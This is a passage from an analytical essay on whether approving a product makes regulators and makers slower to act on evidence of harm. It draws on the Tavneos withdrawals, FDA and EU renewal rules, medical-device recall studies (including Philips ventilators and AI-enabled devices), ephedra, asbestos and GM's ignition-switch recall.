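The FDA had already taken a milder step in 2014. It stopped rating the tablets as interchangeable with Concerta, which discourages pharmacists from substituting them. This probably removed much of the risk to patients, and therefore much of the pressure to finish the case. Carpenter argued that officials without a milder penalty will wait too long to act. Here the FDA had one and used it quickly, but then left the harder decision unfinished.

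A maker can prevent this kind of dispute by committing itself in advance. In 2022 Amylyx promised to withdraw its drug for the nerve disease ALS if a larger trial failed. Pink Sheet described the FDA's own authority as seldom used and potentially slow, and asked whether the pledge was worth more. Nobody could have forced Amylyx to keep its promise, but it announced the withdrawal about four weeks after the trial failed in March 2024. The promise worked much like the rules in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment, where accepting a stopping rule at launch helped executives.

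### Tavneos in four jurisdictions

Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada all approved Tavneos based on the same 331-patient trial. In 2025 all four faced the same new evidence about it.

The evidence came from a shareholder lawsuit against the original maker, ChemoCentryx. In May 2025 the shareholders' expert reported that the trial had first missed its main goal. Staff who could see which treatment each patient had received then picked nine patients for reassessment. Five patients on Tavneos moved from "not in sustained remission" to "sustained remission", and the result became statistically significant. The FDA received only the second result. In August 2025 Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx, confirmed the main facts but defended the reassessment.

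| Regulator | Approval | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2021 | Asked for documents in July 2025, requested voluntary withdrawal in January 2026, proposed withdrawal in April 2026 |
| European Union | January 2022 | Began a review on 29 January 2026, revoked the approval on 4 August 2026 |
| Britain | May 2022 | Stopped supply to new patients on 1 September 2026, plans to revoke on 1 March 2027 |
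| Canada | April 2022 | Decided to remove the drug, with supply to existing patients until 22 May 2027 |

The European Union finished its process before the FDA did, although the FDA started first. Amgen took no more than 12 days to refuse the FDA's request for a voluntary withdrawal of Tavneos, Fierce Pharma reported in *Amgen resists FDA request to pull rare disease drug Tavneos*. Wexler reported in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy* that the American decision was still pending on 31 August.

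All four regulators had an approval to defend, so the difference in speed must have another cause, and legal procedure is a likely one. *Timetable for the procedure* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency issued on the first day of its review, gave the company 18 days to answer questions. In the United States, Amgen filed its case 87 days after the FDA's proposal and asked for a hearing. But the European review also benefited from the months the FDA had already spent getting the facts from Amgen. Amgen is also an American company, so its case raises the same question about closeness to industry as Boeing's and Servier's did.

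This case was also easier than most for officials who worry about their reputation, because they could blame the maker for misleading them. The FDA said publicly that it could no longer conclude that Tavneos had ever been validly shown to work. An agency would find that harder to say about a drug whose faults its own reviewers had missed. The case is still somewhat awkward for the FDA. Its advisers were split in 2021, and BioCentury's *Asking Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, FDA revisits years-old data issue* (2026) points out that they had discussed a related question about how to interpret the results.

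### Separating approval from monitoring

Two American reports from 2006, written in the aftermath of Vioxx, looked at who should decide what to do about harm found after approval. One was by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It studied how the FDA had handled four drugs and found that the agency had no clear criteria for deciding what safety action to take or when. The FDA's Office of Drug Safety could only advise. It had also had eight directors in ten years, which probably weakened its position in disagreements with the office that had approved the drugs.

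In one of the four cases, safety staff recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava because of liver failure, and the approving office disagreed. Arava is still on sale, and doctors prescribe it widely. If the safety staff had been in charge, patients might have lost a useful drug. The two offices judged the same evidence differently, but this doesn't show that the approving office was wrong.

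Later that year, the Institute of Medicine, a body of experts that advises the US government, published *The Future of Drug Safety*. The report found that the FDA had too little authority and money for monitoring drugs after approval, and that relations between the two offices were poor. It recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, that safety staff join the teams reviewing new drugs, and that the FDA re-examine the evidence on every new drug within five years of approval. It didn't recommend a separate safety agency.

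One reason not to separate safety decisions fully from approval is that the office that approved a drug knows most about its benefits. An office responsible only for safety gets blamed for deaths but gets little credit for the patients a drug helps, so it might act faster simply because it ignores the drug's benefits.

Since 2012, the European Union has had a separate committee for drug safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which assesses evidence of harm and recommends what to do. But for drugs approved for the whole union, the committee that assesses new drugs for approval still adopts the final opinion of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and the European Commission then makes the binding decision. EMA's *Tavneos* (2026) records that the safety committee contributed advice on liver monitoring for the drug Tavneos. The approval committee, which had originally recommended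 the drug, recommended revoking its approval after a review of just under five months. The speed of the European decision is therefore decent evidence that approvers can reverse themselves quickly, but poor evidence for separating safety review from approval.

The United States separates the decisions differently. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's acting head, stepped aside from the Makena case because she had been involved in it earlier at the drug centre. The 2022 reform requires that the person who decides an appeal had no part in proposing the withdrawal and doesn't work under anyone who did. This protects the maker from an official who has already decided against it, but it doesn't bar someone who approved the drug, which is the conflict that would matter for lock-in. Marks, however, ran a different FDA centre and hadn't been responsible for approving Pepaxto.

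The outside decision-makers agreed with the drug centre on all three accelerated approvals, so moving the final decision elsewhere changed none of the outcomes. It might matter more when the approving office doesn't want to act, but such cases rarely reach a hearing because the office must first propose the withdrawal.

### Approvals that expire

European approvals normally last five years. The maker then applies for renewal. Once renewed, the approval usually has no end date, although regulators can require one more five-year renewal if they have safety concerns. Conditional approvals, the closest European equivalent to accelerated approval, need renewal every year.

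Requiring renewal should make an approval easier to reverse, because the maker has to apply and officials can refuse without having to withdraw anything. Mediator seems to have left the Spanish and Italian markets this way, if the French Senate's account is right. A review at five years could also be well timed, because it would often fall between the first report of harm and withdrawal. Among the drugs launched after 1960 in the Oxford review, the median time from launch to the first report of harm was four years, and the median time to withdrawal was ten.

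The evidence from conditional approvals is mixed. Pink Sheet's *EMA Recommends Revoking EU Approval For Novartis's Sickle Cell Disease Drug* reports that the European Medicines Agency recommended revoking approval of Adakveo after a follow-up trial failed to confirm the drug's benefit. The agency made the recommendation in May 2023, about four months after the trial result, without waiting for the approval to come up for renewal.

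Annual renewal in Europe was slower than an FDA request in the case of Blenrep, another drug for multiple myeloma. A follow-up trial failed in November 2022, and that month the drug's maker, GSK, agreed to the FDA's request to withdraw it in the United States. The European agency didn't recommend against renewal until September 2023, and GSK then requested a re-examination. A drug also stays on sale while regulators consider a renewal application filed on time, so its maker still benefits from delay even though approval expires each year.

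In 2023 the European Commission proposed abolishing the routine five-year renewal of drug approvals to reduce paperwork. Regulators already review safety reports throughout a drug's life, and a renewal that they nearly always grant adds little. An expiry date would do more if the approval lapsed unless somebody produced new evidence.

### What hearings are for

Amgen (2026) argues for a hearing on Tavneos. More than 8,000 Americans have taken the drug for a rare disease that can destroy the kidneys and lungs, and the older treatment relies heavily on steroids with serious side effects. Amgen also commissioned researchers at Duke University to reassess the trial's patients without knowing which treatment each had received, and it argues that the evidence as a whole shows the drug works. Amgen profits from the drug, but if the company is right, withdrawing the drug would also harm patients.

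Regulators sometimes disagree about drugs that one of them has rejected. European officials kept Avastin's approval for breast cancer in combination with one chemotherapy drug. In August 2022, they approved Pepaxto, under the name Pepaxti, for a narrower group of patients, after seeing the same trial that led the FDA to withdraw it. Blenrep returned to both markets in 2025 as part of a combination treatment, after new trials. These cases don't prove that the FDA was wrong, but a manufacturer's objections aren't always a delaying tactic.

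The value of a hearing depends on how long it takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a proposed withdrawal is a mistake that would deprive patients of 100 units of benefit, and that a hearing would always catch the mistake. The hearing would save patients 10 units on average. But there is a 90% chance that the withdrawal is right, in which case each month of waiting does 1 unit of harm, so delay does an average of 0.9 units of harm a month. The hearing is therefore worth holding if it takes less than about 11 months. A hearing that took as long as the Pepaxto appeal would give patients a net gain of about 3 units, while one that took as long as the Makena hearing would give them a net loss of 17.

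Regulators can also reduce the harm done while they wait. The British medicines regulator stopped new patients from starting Tavneos but let existing patients keep taking it for six months while their doctors found alternatives (MHRA, 2026). Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* describes a similar plan. Both regulators had already made their decisions, but the FDA could seek the same restriction while a hearing is pending. If the restriction halved the monthly harm in the example, a hearing could take 22 months before it did more harm than good. If it also halved sales, it would halve the maker's reward for delay.

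## Medical devices: does stricter review go with slower recalls?

Medical devices let us compare how organisations behave after strict and light review. Drug withdrawals don't allow this comparison, because nearly all modern drugs pass the same kind of review. The FDA lets some devices onto the American market only after clinical trials, clears many more because they resemble a product already on sale, and doesn't review others at all. It applies the same recall rules to all of them. If approval makes organisations slower to react, and stricter approval makes them slower still, the most strictly reviewed devices should have the longest delays between the discovery of a fault and a recall.

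### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III (high risk), such as a pacemaker | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually from a clinical trial |
| 510(k) clearance | Class II (moderate risk), such as a powered wheelchair | That the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often from laboratory tests |
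| Exempt | Most of Class I (low risk), such as a tongue depressor | Nothing |

The FDA reserves the strictest review for the most dangerous devices, so a difference in recall speed between review routes may come from the devices themselves.

The law made an exception for certain older types of Class III device, which the FDA could clear through 510(k). *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, cites a count of 228 high-risk devices cleared this way from 2003 to 2007. These devices would make a better comparison group than wheelchairs because they were high-risk but lightly reviewed.

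### Who starts a recall

Drug withdrawals often depend on the regulator, but device makers start almost every recall themselves. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The maker found the problem in 3,788 of them (96%). The FDA found it in another 145 and told the maker, which then recalled the device. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It gained the power to order device recalls in 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992.

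Officials attached to an approval can therefore directly delay only a few recalls, although they might be slow to press a maker that isn't acting. The device records are mostly evidence about whether approval makes the company that received it slower to act.

The FDA's device centre both authorises devices and decides how serious each recall is. In 2019 it reorganised its staff into teams that follow a product from review through its time on sale. The people who know a device best therefore see complaints about it, but some of them may also have approved it and so have a reason to defend that decision.

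Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so Class I recalls are the most serious. In the audit, 9% of recalls were Class I. One involved blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart.

Many recalls only correct a device, and the correction can be inadequate. In 2022 the FDA warned doctors that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, and two days later the maker sent new advice. The maker did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints. A study that measures the time to the first notice would record the company as acting in 2022, two years before it solved the problem.

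GAO also found long delays at the FDA, but most came after the maker had acted. The FDA took an average of 263 business days, about a year, to close a Class I recall after the maker had completed it. Officials blamed a shortage of staff. This average measures how long the FDA takes to confirm that a recall has worked, so it provides little evidence about reaction time.

### How often is not how fast

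*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covers 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 for faults that could cause serious harm or death. Of these, 80 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) involved devices with premarket approval and 8 (7%) involved exempt devices.

Those shares seem to favour strict review, but far more devices take the 510(k) route. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (2021), Dubin, Simon and colleagues followed every device that entered the market by either route between 2008 and 2017.

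| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| At least one recall by the end of 2019 | 84 (27.1%) | 3,012 (10.7%) |
| At least one Class I recall | 16 (5.2%) | 216 (0.8%) |

Devices with 510(k) clearance made up 93% of those with a Class I recall. But Dubin and colleagues found that, after allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the Class I recall rate.

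Part of this gap may come from how Dubin and colleagues counted devices. Makers often change an approved device through supplements to the original approval. The Riata defibrillator leads had 78 supplements between 1996 and 2012, according to Medtech Insight's *Study: Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications*. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals, but a fault introduced by a supplement still counted against the original device. An earlier study, which probably counted supplements as separate devices, put the chance of a serious recall at 0.45%, less than a tenth of Dubin's figure.

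None of these rates measures how quickly anyone reacted. Suppose 30 of every 100 strictly reviewed devices develop a fault, and their makers recall them 200 days after learning of it. Among lightly reviewed devices, 10 of every 100 develop a fault, and their makers recall them after 50 days. The strictly reviewed group has three times the recall rate, even though its makers take four times as long to act.

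Dubin and colleagues suggest that approved devices have the higher rate because they are riskier and more often subject to follow-up studies. That fits the view that approval makes later action possible, since follow-up studies reveal faults. But it has more to do with how faults are found than with how organisations respond to them.

Time from release to recall has the same problem. In a study of high-risk devices reported by RAPS, about 35% had a recall by July 2025, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. Causes that existed before release, such as poor design, accounted for 72% of the recalls, and reviewers had missed them. The 2.6 years include both the time before someone noticed the fault and the time the maker then took to act.

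Mezher (2020) reported in *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds* that, among devices with premarket approval, those given an expedited review had more recalls, and sooner after going on sale. Lighter review therefore appears to go with faster recalls, but this may not be because organisations responded faster to evidence of harm. A hurried review may let through more common faults, which show up sooner, and the FDA expedites new kinds of device that may be riskier anyway.

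### From known defect to recall

Mukherjee and Sinha (2018) measured how firms react more directly. In *Product Recall Decisions in Medical Device Supply Chains*, they looked for bias in how makers respond to users' reports of harm. They applied econometric and predictive methods to a large body of written reports to identify firms that had reacted too little or too much.

They found both errors. Firms were more likely to overreact when the reports described severe harm, according to the University of Illinois, where Mukherjee works. They were more likely to underreact when the reports had a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning they were a fairly reliable guide to a real problem. Underreacting to reliable reports fits a bias called system neglect, which is among the paper's keywords. People with this bias respond to the reports in front of them and pay too little attention to how reliable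 such reports usually are, so they do too little about good evidence and too much about poor evidence.

A firm could underreact in this way even if nobody had approved the device, so underreaction alone isn't a sign of lock-in. The result also depends on how the researchers estimated the correct reaction.

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, a later paper by Mukherjee and three other researchers, covers 2,144 device recalls by 50 listed companies from 2002 to 2015. They measured how long companies took to recall a device after learning of a defect. Companies were slower when the chief executive owned more of the stock, especially if the defect was serious. A 2% increase in the chief executive's shareholding was associated with a delay of 26 days, according to the University of Illinois. Waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average stock market penalty.

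The make-up of the board seems to matter too. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* covers 4,271 recalls of devices, drugs and biological products. According to Lehigh University's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, firms with women on the board announced serious recalls 28 days (35%) sooner than firms with all-male boards, which implies that the all-male firms took about 80 days. Firms that appoint women may also differ in other ways that make them quicker.

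Neither timing study was designed to compare review routes. But if a chief executive's shareholding can shift a recall by several weeks, anyone comparing the routes without accounting for who runs each company could easily mistake that shift for an effect of approval.

### The Philips recall

In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep. The devices contained noise-reducing polyurethane foam that could crumble into the air patients breathed. The devices had reached the American market through 510(k), so Philips's slow reaction followed the lighter kind of review.

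| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Philips starts to receive complaints of black particles |
| October 2015 | Philips contacts its foam supplier about the problem |
| November 2015 | Another Philips business introduces regular replacement of the part containing the foam in some ventilators |
| August 2016 | The supplier confirms that the foam can break down |
| April–June 2018 | Philips opens an inquiry, rates harm as unlikely and closes it |
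| June 2019 | Philips opens a formal investigation that includes sleep apnoea machines |
| January 2020 | Senior managers discuss the problem |
| January 2021 | Laboratory tests find that the foam can damage genes |
| 14 June 2021 | Philips announces the recall |
| 30 June 2021 | The FDA warns users |
| July 2021 | The FDA rates the recall as Class I |

The 2010 date comes from a ProPublica investigation. Brusco (2023) summarises its finding that Philips withheld most of the early warnings from the FDA. Most of the other dates before the recall come from the FDA's inspection of the factory between August and November 2021. These dates are based on an inspector's observations, not a final ruling by the agency.

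The 222,000 complaints reported in headlines such as Medtech Insight's *Damning FDA-483* were all those since 2008 that contained words like "particles", "airway" or "black", and many may have had nothing to do with foam. In April 2021 Philips confirmed 1,254 foam complaints since 2014, 110 of them from before 2018.

Philips took 11 years to act counting from the first complaints, more than five and a half years from the message to the supplier, over 16 months from the managers' meeting, and five months from the laboratory results. Even the shortest of these is well above the 80 days implied by the boardroom study.

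The 2018 inquiry explains some of the delay. Philips counted 17 cases and reasoned that a patient's airways would filter out the particles. But people who need a ventilator may have damaged lungs, and some breathe through an opening in the neck. Philips also cited a protective filter, but the ventilators could run without it. The inquiry did not cover the sleep apnoea machines, although they contained the same foam. In August 2018 Philips staff wrote that tests had confirmed that the foam broke down in heat and humidity, and that the company had decided to keep it in its ventilators.

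By then Philips had a design and a closed inquiry to defend. The FDA's clearance may have made the company more confident, but the inspector recorded no sign that managers relied on it. Philips's commitment to its own decisions, or the cost of replacing millions of machines, could explain the delay equally well.

The FDA had reports matching at least 14 of the 17 cases, filed by Philips or somebody else, although the inspector didn't date them. But the agency receives 2 to 4 million reports a year about all devices, and when Philips searched the FDA's database in early 2021, it found only three reports about foam in these ventilators. So the FDA was probably slow before the recall more because it failed to detect the problem than because it refused to reverse a clearance. It warned the public 16 days after Philips acted, and its later measures restricted the production and sale of new machines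 at several Philips sites.

It is still uncertain how much harm the foam did. The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths since 2021, but these reports don't show that the machines caused the deaths, and publicity leads to more reports. Philips maintains that later testing found serious harm unlikely. Philips (2026) adds that further tests requested by the FDA in 2023 support the earlier results. The company was still repairing ventilators in May 2026, almost five years after the recall began. Patients who depend on a ventilator can't stop using it while they wait, so the reversal placed a heavy burden on them as well as on Philips.

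### Immunity from lawsuits

Premarket approval gives a maker legal protection that 510(k) clearance usually doesn't. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. He and his wife sued under New York law, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 in *Riegel v. Medtronic*.

Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for devices. The Court reasoned that premarket approval sets federal requirements for a particular device, and that a jury's award under state law would in effect add another. Patients therefore generally can't sue over the design or warnings of an approved device if its maker followed the terms of the approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused to give a 510(k) device the same protection, noting that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket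 approval.

This immunity could make a company slower even if nobody there felt committed to the approval. Suppose each month of delay earns a maker $2 million in profit but exposes it to $3 million in expected damages, so it does better to recall the device now. If immunity removes two thirds of the damages, the maker instead gains $1 million for each month it waits.

The effect is probably not this simple. Patients can still sue if the maker broke federal rules, for example by departing from the approved manufacturing process. Some federal appeals courts also allow suits for failing to report injuries to the FDA, though others don't. A company that delays a recall also risks a fall in its share price and the loss of doctors' trust. Liability can also discourage recalls, because patients and their lawyers learn from a recall announcement that they may have a claim.

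There is little evidence on whether this immunity changes how companies behave. Philips didn't have it, yet the threat of lawsuits didn't make the company act quickly, and it later agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle American injury claims. Nearly all the approved devices in Dubin's study came to market after the *Riegel* ruling, and more than a quarter had a recall, so immunity doesn't stop recalls, though it may delay them.

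Researchers could test this by comparing the two routes before and after 2008. If immunity matters, makers should have become slower to react with approved devices but not with 510(k) devices. The study of chief executives includes recalls from both periods. The change might be small, though, because most federal appeals courts that had considered immunity had already sided with the makers before 2008.

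### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices, such as programs that look for signs of a stroke in brain scans, reach the American market through 510(k). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events among them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events.

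About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Still, only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The 60 recalled devices averaged three events each, so a few devices with repeated recalls strongly affect the 43% figure.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers reported no clinical testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers 903 devices, gives a median of 1.2 years from authorisation to recall.

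These short intervals could mean that makers react quickly because software is easy to correct, or that untested products have common faults, which users notice soon. Both studies measure time from release, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls, which may have excluded some of the fastest fixes.

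Reporting is also weak. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports of harm or malfunction between 2010 and 2023, little more than one each on average. When a program misses a tumour, doctors may blame the scan or themselves and never report the software.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which wouldn't depend on doctors reporting faults.

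### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to isolate the effect of review route on how quickly makers react to defects. Such a study would need similar devices that went through different routes, the date each maker learned of the defect, and devices with equally worrying complaints that nobody recalled.

*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* compares review routes within one kind of implant, which removes much of the difference in risk, but it measures how often recalls happen rather than how quickly. The Class III devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) would also be good to study, though researchers would still have to separate the effect of approval from the effect of the legal immunity that comes with it.

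Dates are another difficulty, because makers themselves report when they became aware of a defect and have an interest in choosing a late date. Reports of harm offer a partial check, but nearly 30% of those sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022 were late or lacked valid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

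Serious recalls of approved devices are also rare. Dubin and colleagues found 16 approved devices with a Class I recall, against 216 with 510(k) clearance. If makers take 80 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 80 days, chance could easily produce a gap of 40 days between groups of those sizes. Including every class of recall would reduce the gap that chance could produce to about 17 days, but it would mix dangerous faults with minor ones such as misprinted labels.

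An experiment would avoid some of these problems. In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) tested how 167 device-industry managers made recall decisions. Researchers could give such managers identical complaints about one device, and tell a random half that it had premarket approval and the rest that it had 510(k) clearance. A difference in their decisions would show that approval affects managers' judgement, though not how they would act with their own product and shares at stake.

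## Are products sold without prior approval removed faster?

If sign-off makes organisations slow to act on evidence of harm, products that nobody had to approve should leave the market sooner once the harm is known. In the United States, dietary supplements, industrial chemicals already in use before 1976 and, for crash safety, cars all went on sale without government approval. The best-known cases don't fit the prediction. The herbal stimulant ephedra stayed on sale for about eleven years after the first reports of harm, and a ban on asbestos took far longer.

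### Ephedra

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is a Chinese herb containing ephedrine, a stimulant similar to amphetamine. American companies sold it in pills for weight loss and energy, usually with caffeine. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, they didn't have to show that the pills were safe or effective. To remove a supplement, the FDA had to prove every element of its case that the product posed a "significant or unreasonable risk".

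| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1993 | The FDA's count of reports of harm begins |
| December 1993–September 1995 | Texas officials receive about 500 reports, including eight deaths |
| August 1996 | Over half of the FDA's advisory committee finds no safe dose and recommends removal |
| June 1997 | The FDA proposes a dose limit and warnings |
| April 2000 | The FDA withdraws the dose limit |
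| August 2002 | The largest maker, Metabolife, hands over more than 13,000 complaints |
| February 2004 | The FDA bans ephedra supplements, with effect from April |
| April 2005 | A federal judge in Utah rules against the ban for low doses |
| August 2006 | An appeals court reverses that ruling |
| May 2007 | The Supreme Court refuses to hear the case |

Missing data caused much of the early delay. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Adverse Events Associated with Ephedrine-Containing Products* describes a 44-year-old tennis player who died in December 1993 after taking an ephedra supplement for about three weeks. Investigators found no other cause for his death, but they couldn't prove that the supplement was responsible. Researchers had tested ephedrine as a treatment for obesity, but there was almost no public safety data on the supplements because the law hadn't required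 any. When the FDA proposed a dose limit in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids* (1997), it had more than 800 reports of adverse events. But GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (1999) found that the proposed limit of 8 milligrams a serving was based on only 13 of those reports, and that their quality was questionable. GAO agreed that the reports justified concern but asked for better evidence before the FDA went further.

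Metabolife had some of that evidence when its lawyer told the FDA in February 1999 that the company had "never been made aware of any adverse health events". It had already received at least 138 reports of significant ones, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Adverse Event Reports from Metabolife* (2002). A drug company must tell the FDA about a death or an unexpected hospital admission within 15 days, but supplement makers had no such duty. Crosse (2003), in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*, counted 14,684 complaint records at Metabolife, more than six times as many as the FDA had received about all ephedra products in ten years. They included 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. Most records contained little detail, and in some the only evidence of harm was a single word.

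The burden of proof caused more of the later delay. In March 2000 the FDA concluded that ephedra was a significant public health hazard, but didn't ban it for almost four more years. It commissioned its own pharmacology work and waited for a scientific review funded by the National Institutes of Health. The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) records more than 48,000 public comments, over 41,000 of them form letters, most of which opposed further regulation. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office had joined industry groups in criticizing the 1997 proposal.

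The Utah judge then ruled that the FDA hadn't proved harm at 10 milligrams a day or less. The appeals court disagreed, and Eagan (2006), in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach*, held that a risk is "unreasonable" if it outweighs the benefits, so a small risk can be enough if a product does little good. The FDA had found only modest, short-term weight loss. This makes the delay harder to excuse than a similar delay with a drug, because officials had no proven benefit to protect. The ruling left the burden of proof with the government.

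The health secretary could have declared ephedra an imminent hazard and banned it at once, but by July 2003 no secretary had done this to a supplement. The FDA could also have sued over individual products. Publicity may have contributed as much to the eventual federal ban as proof of harm did. Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died in February 2003, and the FDA reopened its proposal within weeks. Illinois banned ephedra that year, and the largest specialist chain of supplement shops stopped selling it, so many customers lost access before the federal ban.

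### The same stimulant sold as a drug

Companies also sold ephedrine in over-the-counter medicines, which allows a closer comparison. In September 2001 the FDA barred certain medicines that combined ephedrine with another stimulant or a painkiller. Supplements that combined ephedra with caffeine stayed on sale for another two and a half years.

The medicines hadn't needed individual approval either. For many over-the-counter drugs, the FDA publishes a standard, called a monograph, and a company may sell any product that meets it. But an ingredient belongs in a monograph only if experts generally recognise it as safe and effective, so doubt counts against the seller. The burden of proof therefore explains the gap better than approval does. Even with the burden on sellers, though, removal wasn't always quick. The FDA proposed removing all oral ephedrine medicines from over-the-counter sale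 in 1995, but still allowed them for mild asthma in 2004.

An approval requirement made a clearer difference in October 2001, when the government moved to seize $2.8 million worth of pills containing synthetic ephedrine. Their maker had labelled them as supplements, but only ephedrine from plants qualifies as a supplement ingredient. That made them unapproved drugs, which are illegal to sell, so the FDA could act without showing that they had hurt anyone. The maker agreed the next year to have them destroyed. The FDA couldn't remove herbal ephedra on the same ground, because the law allowed it to be sold without approval.

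### Asbestos

By 1960 doctors had linked asbestos to lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gained a general power to ban it only in 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. The act let roughly 60,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without review.

The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a ban on asbestos. In 1989 it issued one that would cover most asbestos products in stages by 1997. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in October 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. Their main objection was that the act allowed only the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and the EPA hadn't shown that warning labels or exposure limits would be inadequate. The EPA had estimated that the whole ban would cost $450 million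 to $800 million and save 148 to 202 lives. But when the judges examined the costs product by product, they found that for some products the ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save only about seven lives.

From then on, the delay came mainly from the law rather than from missing data. The EPA had to compare every plausible alternative before it could ban a substance that everyone agreed was deadly. For the next 25 years it banned no other existing chemical under that part of the act. Britain hadn't approved asbestos in advance either, but it banned chrysotile, the most widely used type, in 1999, and the rest of the European Union had to follow by 2005. Even without a ban, American use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because of lawsuits, workplace limits and lost customers.

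Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test in 2016 and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA then took until March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. Some of these uses were hard to end quickly. Chlorine plants, for example, had built their equipment around asbestos filters, and the rule gives them five to twelve years to convert. Outside titanium dioxide plants, chemical companies may keep asbestos gaskets already in place until they wear out, according to Workers' Compensation's *deadly gap in asbestos rule* (2026).

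Industry associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, and a union and public health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule. It said that changing the rule might take two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025). Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal* reported that the EPA dropped the idea a few weeks later. Rule-making procedure can therefore protect a ban too, because undoing one takes another round of it.

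On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls this the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. But the EPA didn't have to defend its evidence, because Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had shown in time, and with proper evidence, that the rule harmed them or their members. The industry associations had addressed this in barely two sentences of their opening brief.

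The EPA might have lost even if it had taken more care. Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had considered the evidence for a similar rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and struck it down. That rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). An agency that must justify every restriction in court can lose even under the more favourable law of 2016.

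### Cars

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of car before anyone sells it.

General Motors (GM) fitted millions of small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position if a driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked it, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM opened an inquiry into the stalling in November 2004 and closed it a few months later without a fix, because of the cost and time a fix would take. In July 2005 a teenager died in a Chevrolet Cobalt whose airbag didn't open. GM didn't begin its recall until February 2014, more than eight and a half years later. The recall grew to 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted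 claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA had no approval to defend, but it was also slow. In 2007 the head of its defects assessment division proposed an investigation into the Cobalt's airbags, but a review panel saw no clear trend in the figures and rejected it. A Wisconsin state trooper had already connected the ignition switch to the airbags in a crash report that year, and the agency had a copy. Staff considered an investigation again in 2010 and decided against it. The burden of proof may have made them cautious, because a carmaker can contest a recall order in court, where the government must prove that the defect exists. NHTSA had lost such a case against GM in the 1980s, over brakes that locked. But it never opened a formal investigation into the Cobalt, so its main failure was not recognising what its evidence showed.

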